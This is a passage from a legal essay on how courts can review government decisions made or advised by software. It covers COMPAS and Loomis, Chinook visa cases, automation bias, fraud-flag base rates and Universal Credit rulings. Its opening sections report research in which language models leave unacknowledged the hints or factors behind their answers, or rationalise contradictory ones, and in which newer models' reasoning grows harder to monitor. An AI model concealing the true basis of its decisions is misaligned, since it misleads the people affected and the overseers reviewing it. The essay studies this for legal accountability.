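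In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had used the same six kinds of hint and found much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. An agency therefore cannot answer a challenge by citing a single faithfulness rate for its system. Young also reports a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

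Planted hints may make the problem look more common than it is. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for cases where a model justified contradictory answers. They found signs of rationalisation in 13% of cases for the small model GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. All these experiments used quiz questions and do not show how often a model would hide the basis of a benefits decision, but they do show that a court cannot assume the written reasoning is complete.

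### Looking inside the model

Newer models may write out less of their reasoning, in which case a judge who reads the text will see less of what produced the answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

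The alternative is interpretability, the study of the numbers inside the model as it works. Lindsey leads this research at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms completely. In December 2026 he announced that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A court would ideally want a full account of a model's mechanisms, but two of the leading groups no longer make that their priority.

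*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a language model's internal activity into readable text. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of internal numbers in words, the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When they applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this, an unstated factor of the kind that would matter in court.

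But the training does not directly reward true descriptions. The researchers checked their main findings by other methods, and a court would need an expert to do the same. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough as the main safeguard. In litigation, they would be more useful for choosing which fact to change in a rerun of the decision than for proving why an agency refused a claim.

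Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in even the largest models. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. If he is right, an expert could describe the parts of a benefits model much better than now, but would still have to show how those parts combined to refuse a particular claim and whether the statute allowed that.

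### Rulings against systems that rewrite their own rules

European courts have dealt with the problem mainly by restricting which systems the state may use. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French legislation, upheld, subject to conditions, a law that let public bodies make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. The body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. A public body therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

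This ban does not cover a model that engineers train once, test, and freeze after the agency approves it, because such a model does not revise its rules in use. This is true even if nobody can explain the model's results, so a claimant would have to rely on the condition about explanation instead. The ban may also not apply if an official takes part in the decision.

French law separately entitles a person to ask for the criteria an algorithm used and their weights. De Bellis points out that the law makes exceptions for preventing and investigating offences, so someone accused of tax fraud would not get the source code. The Conseil partly made up for this by holding that a public body cannot decide by an algorithm alone if such secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

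The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar position on screening airline passengers. EU law requires airlines to hand over booking data, which police units compare with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). In June 2022 the court held that the phrase "pre-determined criteria" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review.

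The judges also reasoned more broadly that, because such technology is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why a program picked out a particular passenger, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy, especially against discrimination. They had reason to worry about mistakes, since manual checks in 2018 and 2019 had cleared at least five out of six people identified by the automated screening. The concern about opacity also applies to a frozen model. But the holding rests on the wording of one directive, and a court could decline to extend it to welfare or tax.

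In Italy, software assigned newly hired teachers to schools around the country and sent some to distant provinces despite their stated preferences. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held in judgment 2270 of April 2019 that administrative algorithms must be knowable. People must be able to find out who designed an algorithm, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. As Biber notes, the judges recognised that understanding such systems takes technical and statistical skill as well as legal knowledge, but they still required the authority to translate the technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could read. They ruled that the impossibility of understanding how the software had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

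De Bellis reports that an Italian law of 2025 also recognises the duty to give reasons for automated decisions. The requirement suits software that ranks teachers, because somebody wrote the ranking rules and can state them. But a learned model may contain no rule that anyone could translate. If the Italian courts apply their own words literally, they will have to bar such models from many decisions. But if they accept a chart of SHAP values as the translation, the claimant in the example may never learn the effect of her move.

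### Whether judges should set the standard

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, thinks courts should decide what counts as an adequate explanation. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she argues that judges can do this case by case, as they have developed much other law. A defendant who faces a longer sentence because of a risk score needs a different explanation than a court reviewing an agency's regulation does, and judges can adjust the requirement to the setting. Developers would also learn from the rulings what kind of explanation the public needs, without waiting for legislation. Sales cites her when he suggests that courts work out when the duty to explain a system should shift to the public authority, which has the information.

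A common reply is that this asks more of machines than of people. The reasons people give are often rationalisations too. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. When the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. A caseworker may be equally mistaken about why they refused a claim just before lunch.

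Courts do not normally try to find out what went on in an official's head. But the English planning case shows that written reasons also bind the public body that gives them. The council had to stand by its official reasons, whether or not they were its real ones, and the court could quash the decision because those reasons were bad. A judge could likewise hold an agency to the reasons it adopts from a language model, which would at least stop the agency from inventing better ones later.

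That works only when the stated reason is defective. In the housing benefit example, the stated reason, irregular earnings, is respectable, and the letter omits the improper factor. A prejudiced caseworker can also leave out an improper factor, but a model may apply the same hidden factor to every applicant in the country. The model is also far easier to test. An expert with a working copy can remove a claimant's house move from the data and compare the results in minutes, whereas nobody can make a caseworker forget the move and decide again. So the fallibility of human reasons seems a weak argument for asking less of software.

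Deeks's proposal has a practical weakness because judges see few of these cases and explanation methods change quickly. A court that had approved LIME charts when she published her article would have learned within months that researchers could make the charts misleading. Judges would do better to require the agency to keep a working copy of the system, and to let the claimant choose which facts to change when testing it, than to endorse a particular explanation method.

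## Reviewing officials and judges who rely on a machine's advice

Public bodies often avoid explaining their software by saying that it only advised and a person decided. If that is true, a court can review the person's reasons in the usual way and may never need to understand the program. The best-known American case on this defence is *State v. Loomis*, but it is a limited guide to decisions about benefits or visas because it was a criminal defendant's appeal against a judge's sentence, not judicial review of an agency.

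### How a risk score reached Eric Loomis's sentencing

On 11 February 2013 somebody fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was driving and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven the car only later that evening, and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them.

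Before Loomis was sentenced, the state's corrections department prepared a report on him and attached the results of COMPAS, a risk assessment made by a company called Northpointe. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that COMPAS combines a survey of 137 questions with the person's criminal record, then ranks the person from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. Loomis was rated high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The department's report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

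At Loomis's sentencing, the prosecutor cited his COMPAS scores. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that the tool identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, by Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), lists sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

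Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A psychologist, David Thompson, testified for him that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge could not know whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused the request and said that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

### Secrecy, group data and gender

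The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had made three due process arguments.

He argued first that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check his scores because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores.

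Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, objects that checking the criminal history helps little when the defence does not know how much weight it carries. If the true number of arrests had been 11, Loomis could have corrected the record without learning whether the mistake had changed his score by three points or not at all. The list of 21 questions may also have been incomplete, since the full survey is much longer.

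Research on the tool's accuracy was mixed. A New York study found it satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found the general scale acceptable but not the violence scale. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own. The judges approved the tool even though they said they were not in a position to evaluate this research.

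Loomis's second argument was that he was entitled to an individual sentence and that COMPAS describes groups, much as a car insurer does. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never been violent. The court agreed that letting the score determine the sentence would raise a due process problem. But it thought a judge who weighed the score with everything else could disagree with the score, as the department expected its staff to do in about 10% of cases.

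The third argument was about gender, and the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis thought that being male counted against him. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women the same way, then compared each person with others of their own sex. If a man and a woman had the same raw score, higher than 55% of the men in the comparison group and 75% of the women, he would rank 6 and she would rank 8. On the state's account, then, the method may have helped Loomis.

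The judges did not resolve this disagreement. They held that considering gender makes predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, under which even an accurate generalisation about men and women may be unconstitutional.

### The limits, the warnings and the concurrences

The court restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting probation conditions or asking whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but the score must not be the deciding factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

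These rules are hard to apply separately. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot live safely in the community under supervision will usually send them to prison, and Horne had mentioned the risk tools when he ruled out probation.

The court also required written warnings in any report that includes COMPAS scores:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
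- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It uses a national comparison sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, one of two justices who wrote separately, stressed that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, because reliance would violate due process. An appeal court would struggle to enforce that distinction, since a judge who had relied on a score could easily claim to have only considered it.

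Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have made sentencing judges discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get". They had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

### Did the score make a difference?

The ruling depends heavily on the finding that Horne gave the scores "little or no weight". The main evidence for this was what Horne said after Loomis challenged the sentence. According to Rosenberg, the intermediate appeal court, which had passed the case up, thought he had relied on the scores. An English court applying *Ermakov* would be wary of an official who explained a decision this way afterwards.

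Horne may have been sincere and still wrong about his own reasoning. People tend to start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers showed online participants the same 40 defendants with COMPAS scores raised or lowered by up to three points. The participants' average risk ratings were 5.96 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones.

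"Determinative" is also a demanding standard. A score that leads a judge to add six months to a five-year sentence has not determined the outcome in the court's sense, even though it lengthens the defendant's time in prison.

The best reply is that the scores probably added very little in this case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed when Loomis went to the US Supreme Court, points out that Horne had discussed his criminal record, work history, treatment needs and offence at length. Horne also believed that Loomis had been in the car during the shooting. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. Without the score, judges would still predict who will reoffend, but by intuition, and defendants can't inspect how a judge weighs the factors either.

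I think that reply defends the result better than it defends the rule.

If a judge's later assurance is enough, almost any use of a secret score will survive an appeal. Judge Smith rejected a similar defence in the Houston teachers' case.

### Do the warnings work?

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also called *State v. Loomis*, predicted that the warnings would fail. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without indicating how serious these are, and a judge who cannot see the formula cannot tell how far to discount the result. Judges also face pressure to use the tools, since several states require them and prominent legal bodies recommend them. When Horne sentenced Loomis, he had not seen the five warnings, only the corrections department's advice about the purpose of the scores.

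Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested warnings about the limits of machine advice on 878 American lay people with jury experience. They used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Max Planck Law's summary of the study reports that the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants did not get better at spotting who would reoffend. Using plainer language or telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

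Participants followed the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for accuracy, but they then tended to reject it when it was closer to the truth. The participants were not judges, and bail differs from sentencing, but the court had no comparable evidence that its warnings would help.

The Harvard comment favors excluding secret tools, or restricting them until more research is done. This seems feasible, since the Department of Justice noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed tools whose factors and weights are public.

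### What later courts have done with *Loomis*

The U.S. Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views in March 2017 and refused to hear the case on 26 June. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling. The government had advised the Court to wait until more lower courts had considered the subject, and doubted that Loomis would benefit from winning, because Horne would have imposed the same sentence. The government agreed with Wisconsin on the secrecy argument, but only because the scores had played a limited part. It thought there might be a violation if a defendant could not see the facts behind a score, or if the score set a presumptive prison term.

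In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge had violated due process by refusing to let a man see the full risk assessment used to set his probation conditions. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide the constitutional question in *State v. Gordon* (2018) because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A defendant who wants to contest a score should therefore object before being sentenced.

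An agency that cites *Loomis* must also account for other differences between sentencing and agency decisions. American sentencing judges have unusually wide freedom to choose what information they consider, and the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Judge Horne relied on an improper factor. Horne also gave his reasons in open court after hearing from Loomis and his lawyer. When a caseworker clears dozens of claims a day from a screen, there is much less assurance that a person really decided.

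### Canada's visa officers

CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, reports that *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) concerned an immigration officer in Ankara who refused a man a work permit because the officer doubted he would leave Canada when it expired. The applicant argued that the decision came from artificial intelligence in Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications.

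Justice Brown of the Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input for a decision, but he called its use irrelevant because he found that an officer had made the decision. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* quotes his view that whether a decision is upheld depends on whether it is reasonable, and that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

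The result seems right if Chinook only displays information. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* describes it as a support tool that neither makes nor recommends decisions. But Brown's reasoning would also cover a program that recommended refusal. One officer might refuse an applicant after reading the file, while another might refuse the same applicant after glancing at a red flag and choosing a standard reason. Their letters could be identical, and a court that asks only whether the refusal was reasonable would not notice that the second officer had hardly considered the application.

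Later applicants have struggled to prove that software displaced the officer. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a woman who pointed out that she and her relatives had received largely the same reasons. The court replied that they had submitted the same documents, and that different reasons would have been more of a problem. It dismissed her concerns about Chinook as speculation. In *Mehrara* (2024), another Chinook case, the court considered how much applicants are entitled to know about such technology. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all". Applicants therefore have little right to the information that might help them prove their case.

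### Fettering and rubber-stamping in English law

English law looks more directly at whether the official considered the case. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from good farmland. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused permission, as his policy required. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let a colleague's objection settle a matter he was supposed to decide himself. An official who refuses every claim that a program marks as high risk makes much the same mistake.

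Public bodies may still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, also from 1970, the government refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials may apply a general rule if they are willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A benefits office could therefore adopt a score of 60 as its usual threshold for an investigation, but its staff would have to be both free and willing to depart from it.

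*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies two other grounds for review. An official who looks only at the score may ignore a relevant consideration or breach the duty to make reasonable inquiries into the facts. Kazim and Tomlinson noted that courts had not yet applied any of these principles to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

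Some claims would not require a court to investigate the official's psychology. If a woman sent in a doctor's letter and the decision shows that nobody considered it, she can win without proving that a score distracted anyone. She would have a harder case if she complained that officials refuse everybody the system flags. Kazim and Tomlinson expect that proving this would require data about patterns of decisions, which the government may not have collected or published.

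Data-protection law has a similar test. Under Britain's 2025 reforms, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". European regulators advise that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. An agency that adds a signature to escape the rules on automated decisions may therefore have to show what the person who signed actually did.

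### How often people follow the machine

In experiments, people defer too readily to computers in some settings but not in others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers who had no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs.

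The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Both conditions could easily arise in a busy office that has just bought an expensive system.

The most relevant experiments on public administration come from the Netherlands, where Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 2,854 people in three studies. Kazim and Tomlinson report that participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a written evaluation and a numerical prediction. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed an algorithm had produced it than when they believed a person had. Civil servants, tested after a national scandal over childcare benefits, were less likely to follow the algorithm. But in one study, participants relied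 more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

Studies of real judges also find that they are fairly independent of risk tools. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk assessment made little overall difference to their decisions. It also describes research by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where higher scores did lead to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges there were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

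Another Virginia study covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation against jail made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed such a recommendation, compared with about 26% when judges chose jail instead. The lead author, Ho, concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. The two percentages alone don't prove this, because judges may have jailed people who were riskier in ways the tool could not detect.

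The same study found that judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely than otherwise similar offenders to receive an alternative to jail, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. An official who departs from the machine's advice may therefore be acting on prejudice rather than judgment.

This evidence makes the Wisconsin court's trust in judges look more reasonable than its critics allowed, although the Virginia results show that scores can still change sentences. The evidence gives less reason to trust caseworkers, who have less time and independence than judges and whom researchers have studied much less.

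Public confidence is a poor guide to whether oversight is real. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought human decisions were fairer than a machine's, but even minimal human review of an algorithm's recommendation removed this gap, except among Black liberals, for whom the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate.

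### What would show real judgment

Override rates can mislead, because officials who check carefully will seldom override a very accurate system. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 claims, the software gives the wrong advice in 50 of them, and officials in each office override it 40 times.

| | Wrong advice corrected | Good advice rejected | Wrong decisions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 35 | 5 | 20 |
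| Office B | 2 | 38 | 86 |

Both offices have an override rate of 4%, but Office A's staff are finding mistakes, while Office B's would have done as well by choosing 40 claims at random. To tell them apart, a court would need a sample of independently rechecked files, or the results of a test in which the agency planted wrong recommendations to see whether staff noticed. Overrides should also be broken down by race and other protected characteristics, given what happened in Virginia.

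Time per case is easier to measure. An official who approves 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day spends an average of 63 seconds on each. That may be enough to confirm a date of birth, but not to read medical evidence. Logs can also show whether she opened the case file before approving the recommendation or saw only a summary generated by the same software.

An official's authority to disagree with a machine's advice depends on her working conditions as well as the wording of a policy. If she needs a manager's approval to reject the advice but not to accept it, or misses her productivity target whenever she stops to investigate, she has a strong reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the advice should not harm an official's career, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. It also suggests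 that officials record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have a sample of their agreements audited.

Recording an official's first judgment would be especially useful in court. If she wrote "pay" before she saw the score and "refuse" afterwards, a judge could ask what changed her mind. Horne left no such record, so the Wisconsin court had to take his word for what he would have done without COMPAS. Under article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is much harder to verify than a recorded judgment, since an official can be aware of the bias and still approve 400 recommendations a day.

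## Testing whether the result is reasonable

An official may follow a fair procedure, give honest reasons, think hard about a program's advice and still reach a bad result. The claimant then has to attack the result itself. How closely a court will look at it depends on where she lives and which public body she is suing. The main tests run roughly from the most lenient to the most searching:

| Test | Where a claimant can use it | What the court asks |
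|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Under the US Constitution, against any public body | Could the measure rationally serve a legitimate aim? |
| Irrationality | England and Wales | Was the decision outside the range open to a reasonable decision-maker? |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Against US federal agencies | Did the agency examine the relevant data and explain its choice satisfactorily? |
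| Reasonableness | Canada | Do the reasons justify the decision, given the facts and the law? |
| Proportionality | Mainly where a decision interferes with a human right | Was the interference suitable, necessary and balanced? |

### Teachers scored on children they never taught

Under rational-basis review, American judges have upheld scores that partly measured other people's work. Florida's Student Success Act of 2011 made growth in students' test results part of teachers' evaluations. The state chose a value-added model, which the trial court's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* describes as an attempt to separate a teacher's effect on test scores from the effects of the students and the school.

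Rating teachers with a model based on their students' test results made some sense for those who taught the tested subjects. But Midpage's *Cook v. Stewart* (2014), a digest of the trial court's ruling, explains that school districts also used the model to rate some teachers on their students' results in subjects they did not teach. Teachers whose students did not take the tests could get a score based on the whole school. A music teacher might therefore get a poor rating because of reading scores, and a first-grade teacher because of ten-year-olds' scores.

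In *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), which other courts cite as *Cook v. Bennett*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected the teachers' appeal. The judges said the model "may even be a poor one" for improving teaching (Education Week, 2015), but held that officials could still rationally think the evaluations would help. The teachers had made that conclusion easier to reach by conceding, as Courthouse News reports, that officials could reasonably believe that a teacher's presence can improve results across a school and that the model can measure the improvement even if nobody designed it to.

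Two federal judges in Tennessee reached similar results in cases that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas summarised in its Houston ruling. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), teachers of untested subjects objected to school-wide scores from a model made by SAS, the company behind Houston's scores. They said the model ignored outside influences on students and had wide margins of error. The judge upheld the scores and gave examples of measures that would fail the test, such as rating a Tennessee teacher on the results of students in Arizona or on whether the Nashville Sounds baseball team had a winning season.

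In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), teachers who had missed out on bonuses challenged the same model. The judge ruled against them mainly on other grounds, but also discussed the statistics and concluded that the Constitution required no more than a "blunt tool". Judge Smith relied on all three cases when he dismissed the Houston teachers' rationality claim.

An automated system can therefore pass this test easily. The government does not have to show that it tested the software or considered better alternatives. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that a legislature may even rely on rational speculation without data.

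### What a 68% confidence level means

The state in *Trout* relied on results at a 68% confidence level. The judge also reasoned that this was surely rational, because a civil court would decide a case on the balance of probabilities, or 51%.

Suppose SAS could measure the same teacher many times, and each time drew a range from one standard error below her score to one standard error above it. About 68% of those ranges would contain her true effect on her students. So about 32% of exactly average teachers would score more than one standard error from average by chance, half of them (16%) below it.

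This shows how often the method misjudges average teachers. A civil court would want to know how many of the teachers with low scores are really weak, which also depends on how many teachers are weak overall.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 teachers, 900 are exactly average and 100 are weak, each with a true effect one standard error below average. The district flags everyone who scores more than one standard error below average, which includes about 143 of the average teachers and 50 of the weak ones. Only 50 of the 193 flagged teachers, or 26%, are weak, although the district used a 68% confidence level.

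The probability can also be higher than 68%. Suppose the district wants to know only whether a teacher is below average, however slightly, and that teachers' true effects follow a bell curve about as wide as the errors in their scores. A teacher who scores exactly one standard error below average then has about a 76% chance of being below average. The confidence level alone is not enough to work out either figure.

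The result in *Trout* may still be right. Rational-basis review doesn't require the state to prove anything about a particular teacher, so a score that is somewhat informative about teachers as a group will usually pass. The comparison with a civil trial adds nothing to this reasoning, and could mislead a later judge who has to decide whether a particular teacher is incompetent.

### A fraud tool that is usually wrong about the people it flags

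The same mistake is more dangerous when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose a benefits agency runs 100,000 claims through a program, and 2% of them are fraudulent. The program catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

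Of the 6,700 people flagged, 4,900 (73%) are innocent, because there are so many honest claimants that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the fraudsters. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the program classifies 95% of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

The tool would easily pass rational-basis review. If the agency investigated 6,700 claims at random, it would expect to find 134 frauds. With the tool it finds 1,800, more than 13 times as many, so using it to decide whom to investigate is sensible. But the chance that a flagged claimant committed fraud is only 27%, well short of the civil standard of proof, so if the agency stopped benefits because of the flag alone, it would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

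The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 67% of the same tool's flags would be correct. If the supplier tested it on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, 95% would be correct. A claimant should therefore ask what share of the test cases were fraudulent, and what investigators found when they followed up real flags. Sales likewise thinks courts should look at whether officials considered a system's accuracy in live use.

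Further evidence can make up for the first check's weakness if it adds new information. A second check with the same error rates, but with errors unrelated to those of the first, would leave 1,620 fraudulent claims and 245 honest ones flagged, so 87% of the flagged claims would be fraudulent. An official who reviews the same data the program used will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

EU law sometimes requires a further check. In *Case 1* (2026), by Zußner, Wang and colleagues, Parona cites a Court of Justice ruling on automated analysis of communications data. The Court required an individual, non-automated re-examination before the authorities took any measure against a person. That would help the 4,900 honest claimants if the reviewer had the time and evidence to clear them.

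### A wage that arrived on Friday

English judges can look for irrationality in the outcome or in the reasoning behind it. Faulty reasoning includes relying heavily on something irrelevant, having no evidence for an important step, or making a serious logical or methodological error. An agency would make such an error if it stopped benefits because its tool "catches 90% of fraud", wrongly taking this to mean that 90% of the people flagged were guilty.

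Some outcomes look irrational even without statistical evidence. In *Case 1*, a website blocked a restaurant owner's application for a pandemic bonus without explanation. Anthony, the British contributor, thinks an English court could call the refusal "unreasonable by design" because the state had in effect invited her to apply and then rejected her arbitrarily.

The leading case on automated benefits is the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and received Universal Credit. Because she had claimed on 31 August, her monthly assessment periods began on the last day of each month. Her employer also paid her on the last day of the month, or earlier if the banks were closed, so when the last day was a Sunday, her wages arrived on the Friday. The computer then counted two months' wages in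 one assessment period and none in the next.

This cost her money because of the work allowance, the amount that a parent could earn each month before losing any benefit. The allowance was £192 in 2018, and each pound she earned above it reduced her benefit by 63p.

| | First period | Second period | Total taken from her benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | £176.40 | £176.40 | £352.80 |
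| Both wages in the first period | £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

She lost £120.96 each time because she could not use the second allowance. Someone with her dates would have lost that amount four times in 2018, about £484 in total. Her benefit also went up and down unpredictably. Another claimant, Claire Woods, got over £1,000 in some months and £64 in one. Woods turned down a promotion and took a secretarial job at a livestock auction house, partly because it agreed to pay her in the first week of the month.

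The software did what the regulations required. The government defended the regulations mainly by arguing that an automated system needs simple rules. It had already spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and said that changing the calculation would cost at least £7.35 million. The alternative was for an official to spend an hour and a half on each correction.

Lady Justice Rose accepted that automation saved money and that any scheme like this needs clear lines, which will be hard on some people. But weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, and the government had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". She could not accept that programmers were unable to make the system recognise a wage paid early and count it in the right month. The problem might affect as many as 85,000 claimants, who could do little to avoid it, and it discouraged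 work, which the scheme was supposed to encourage. She held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix it.

The government did find a solution. Hall's article for the Child Poverty Action Group, *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*, reports that new rules from November 2020 let officials move a wage to another period, and that from August 2021 the computer could identify double payments automatically. The computer still missed some, and staff apparently had to make the adjustments by hand. Rose was right that the problem could be solved, but perhaps overestimated the software a little.

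### The carer paid every four weeks

Sharon Pantellerisco lost a similar case a year later. She worked 16 hours a week as a carer for her grandmother at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. The government caps the total benefits a household can receive, but exempts people who earn at least the equivalent of 16 hours a week at that wage, which came to £569.23 a calendar month. Pantellerisco's employer paid her every four weeks, so in 11 of her 12 assessment periods the computer recorded £525.44. Although she worked the required hours, her recorded earnings were £43.79 too low for the exemption, and she lost about £490 a month in benefit.

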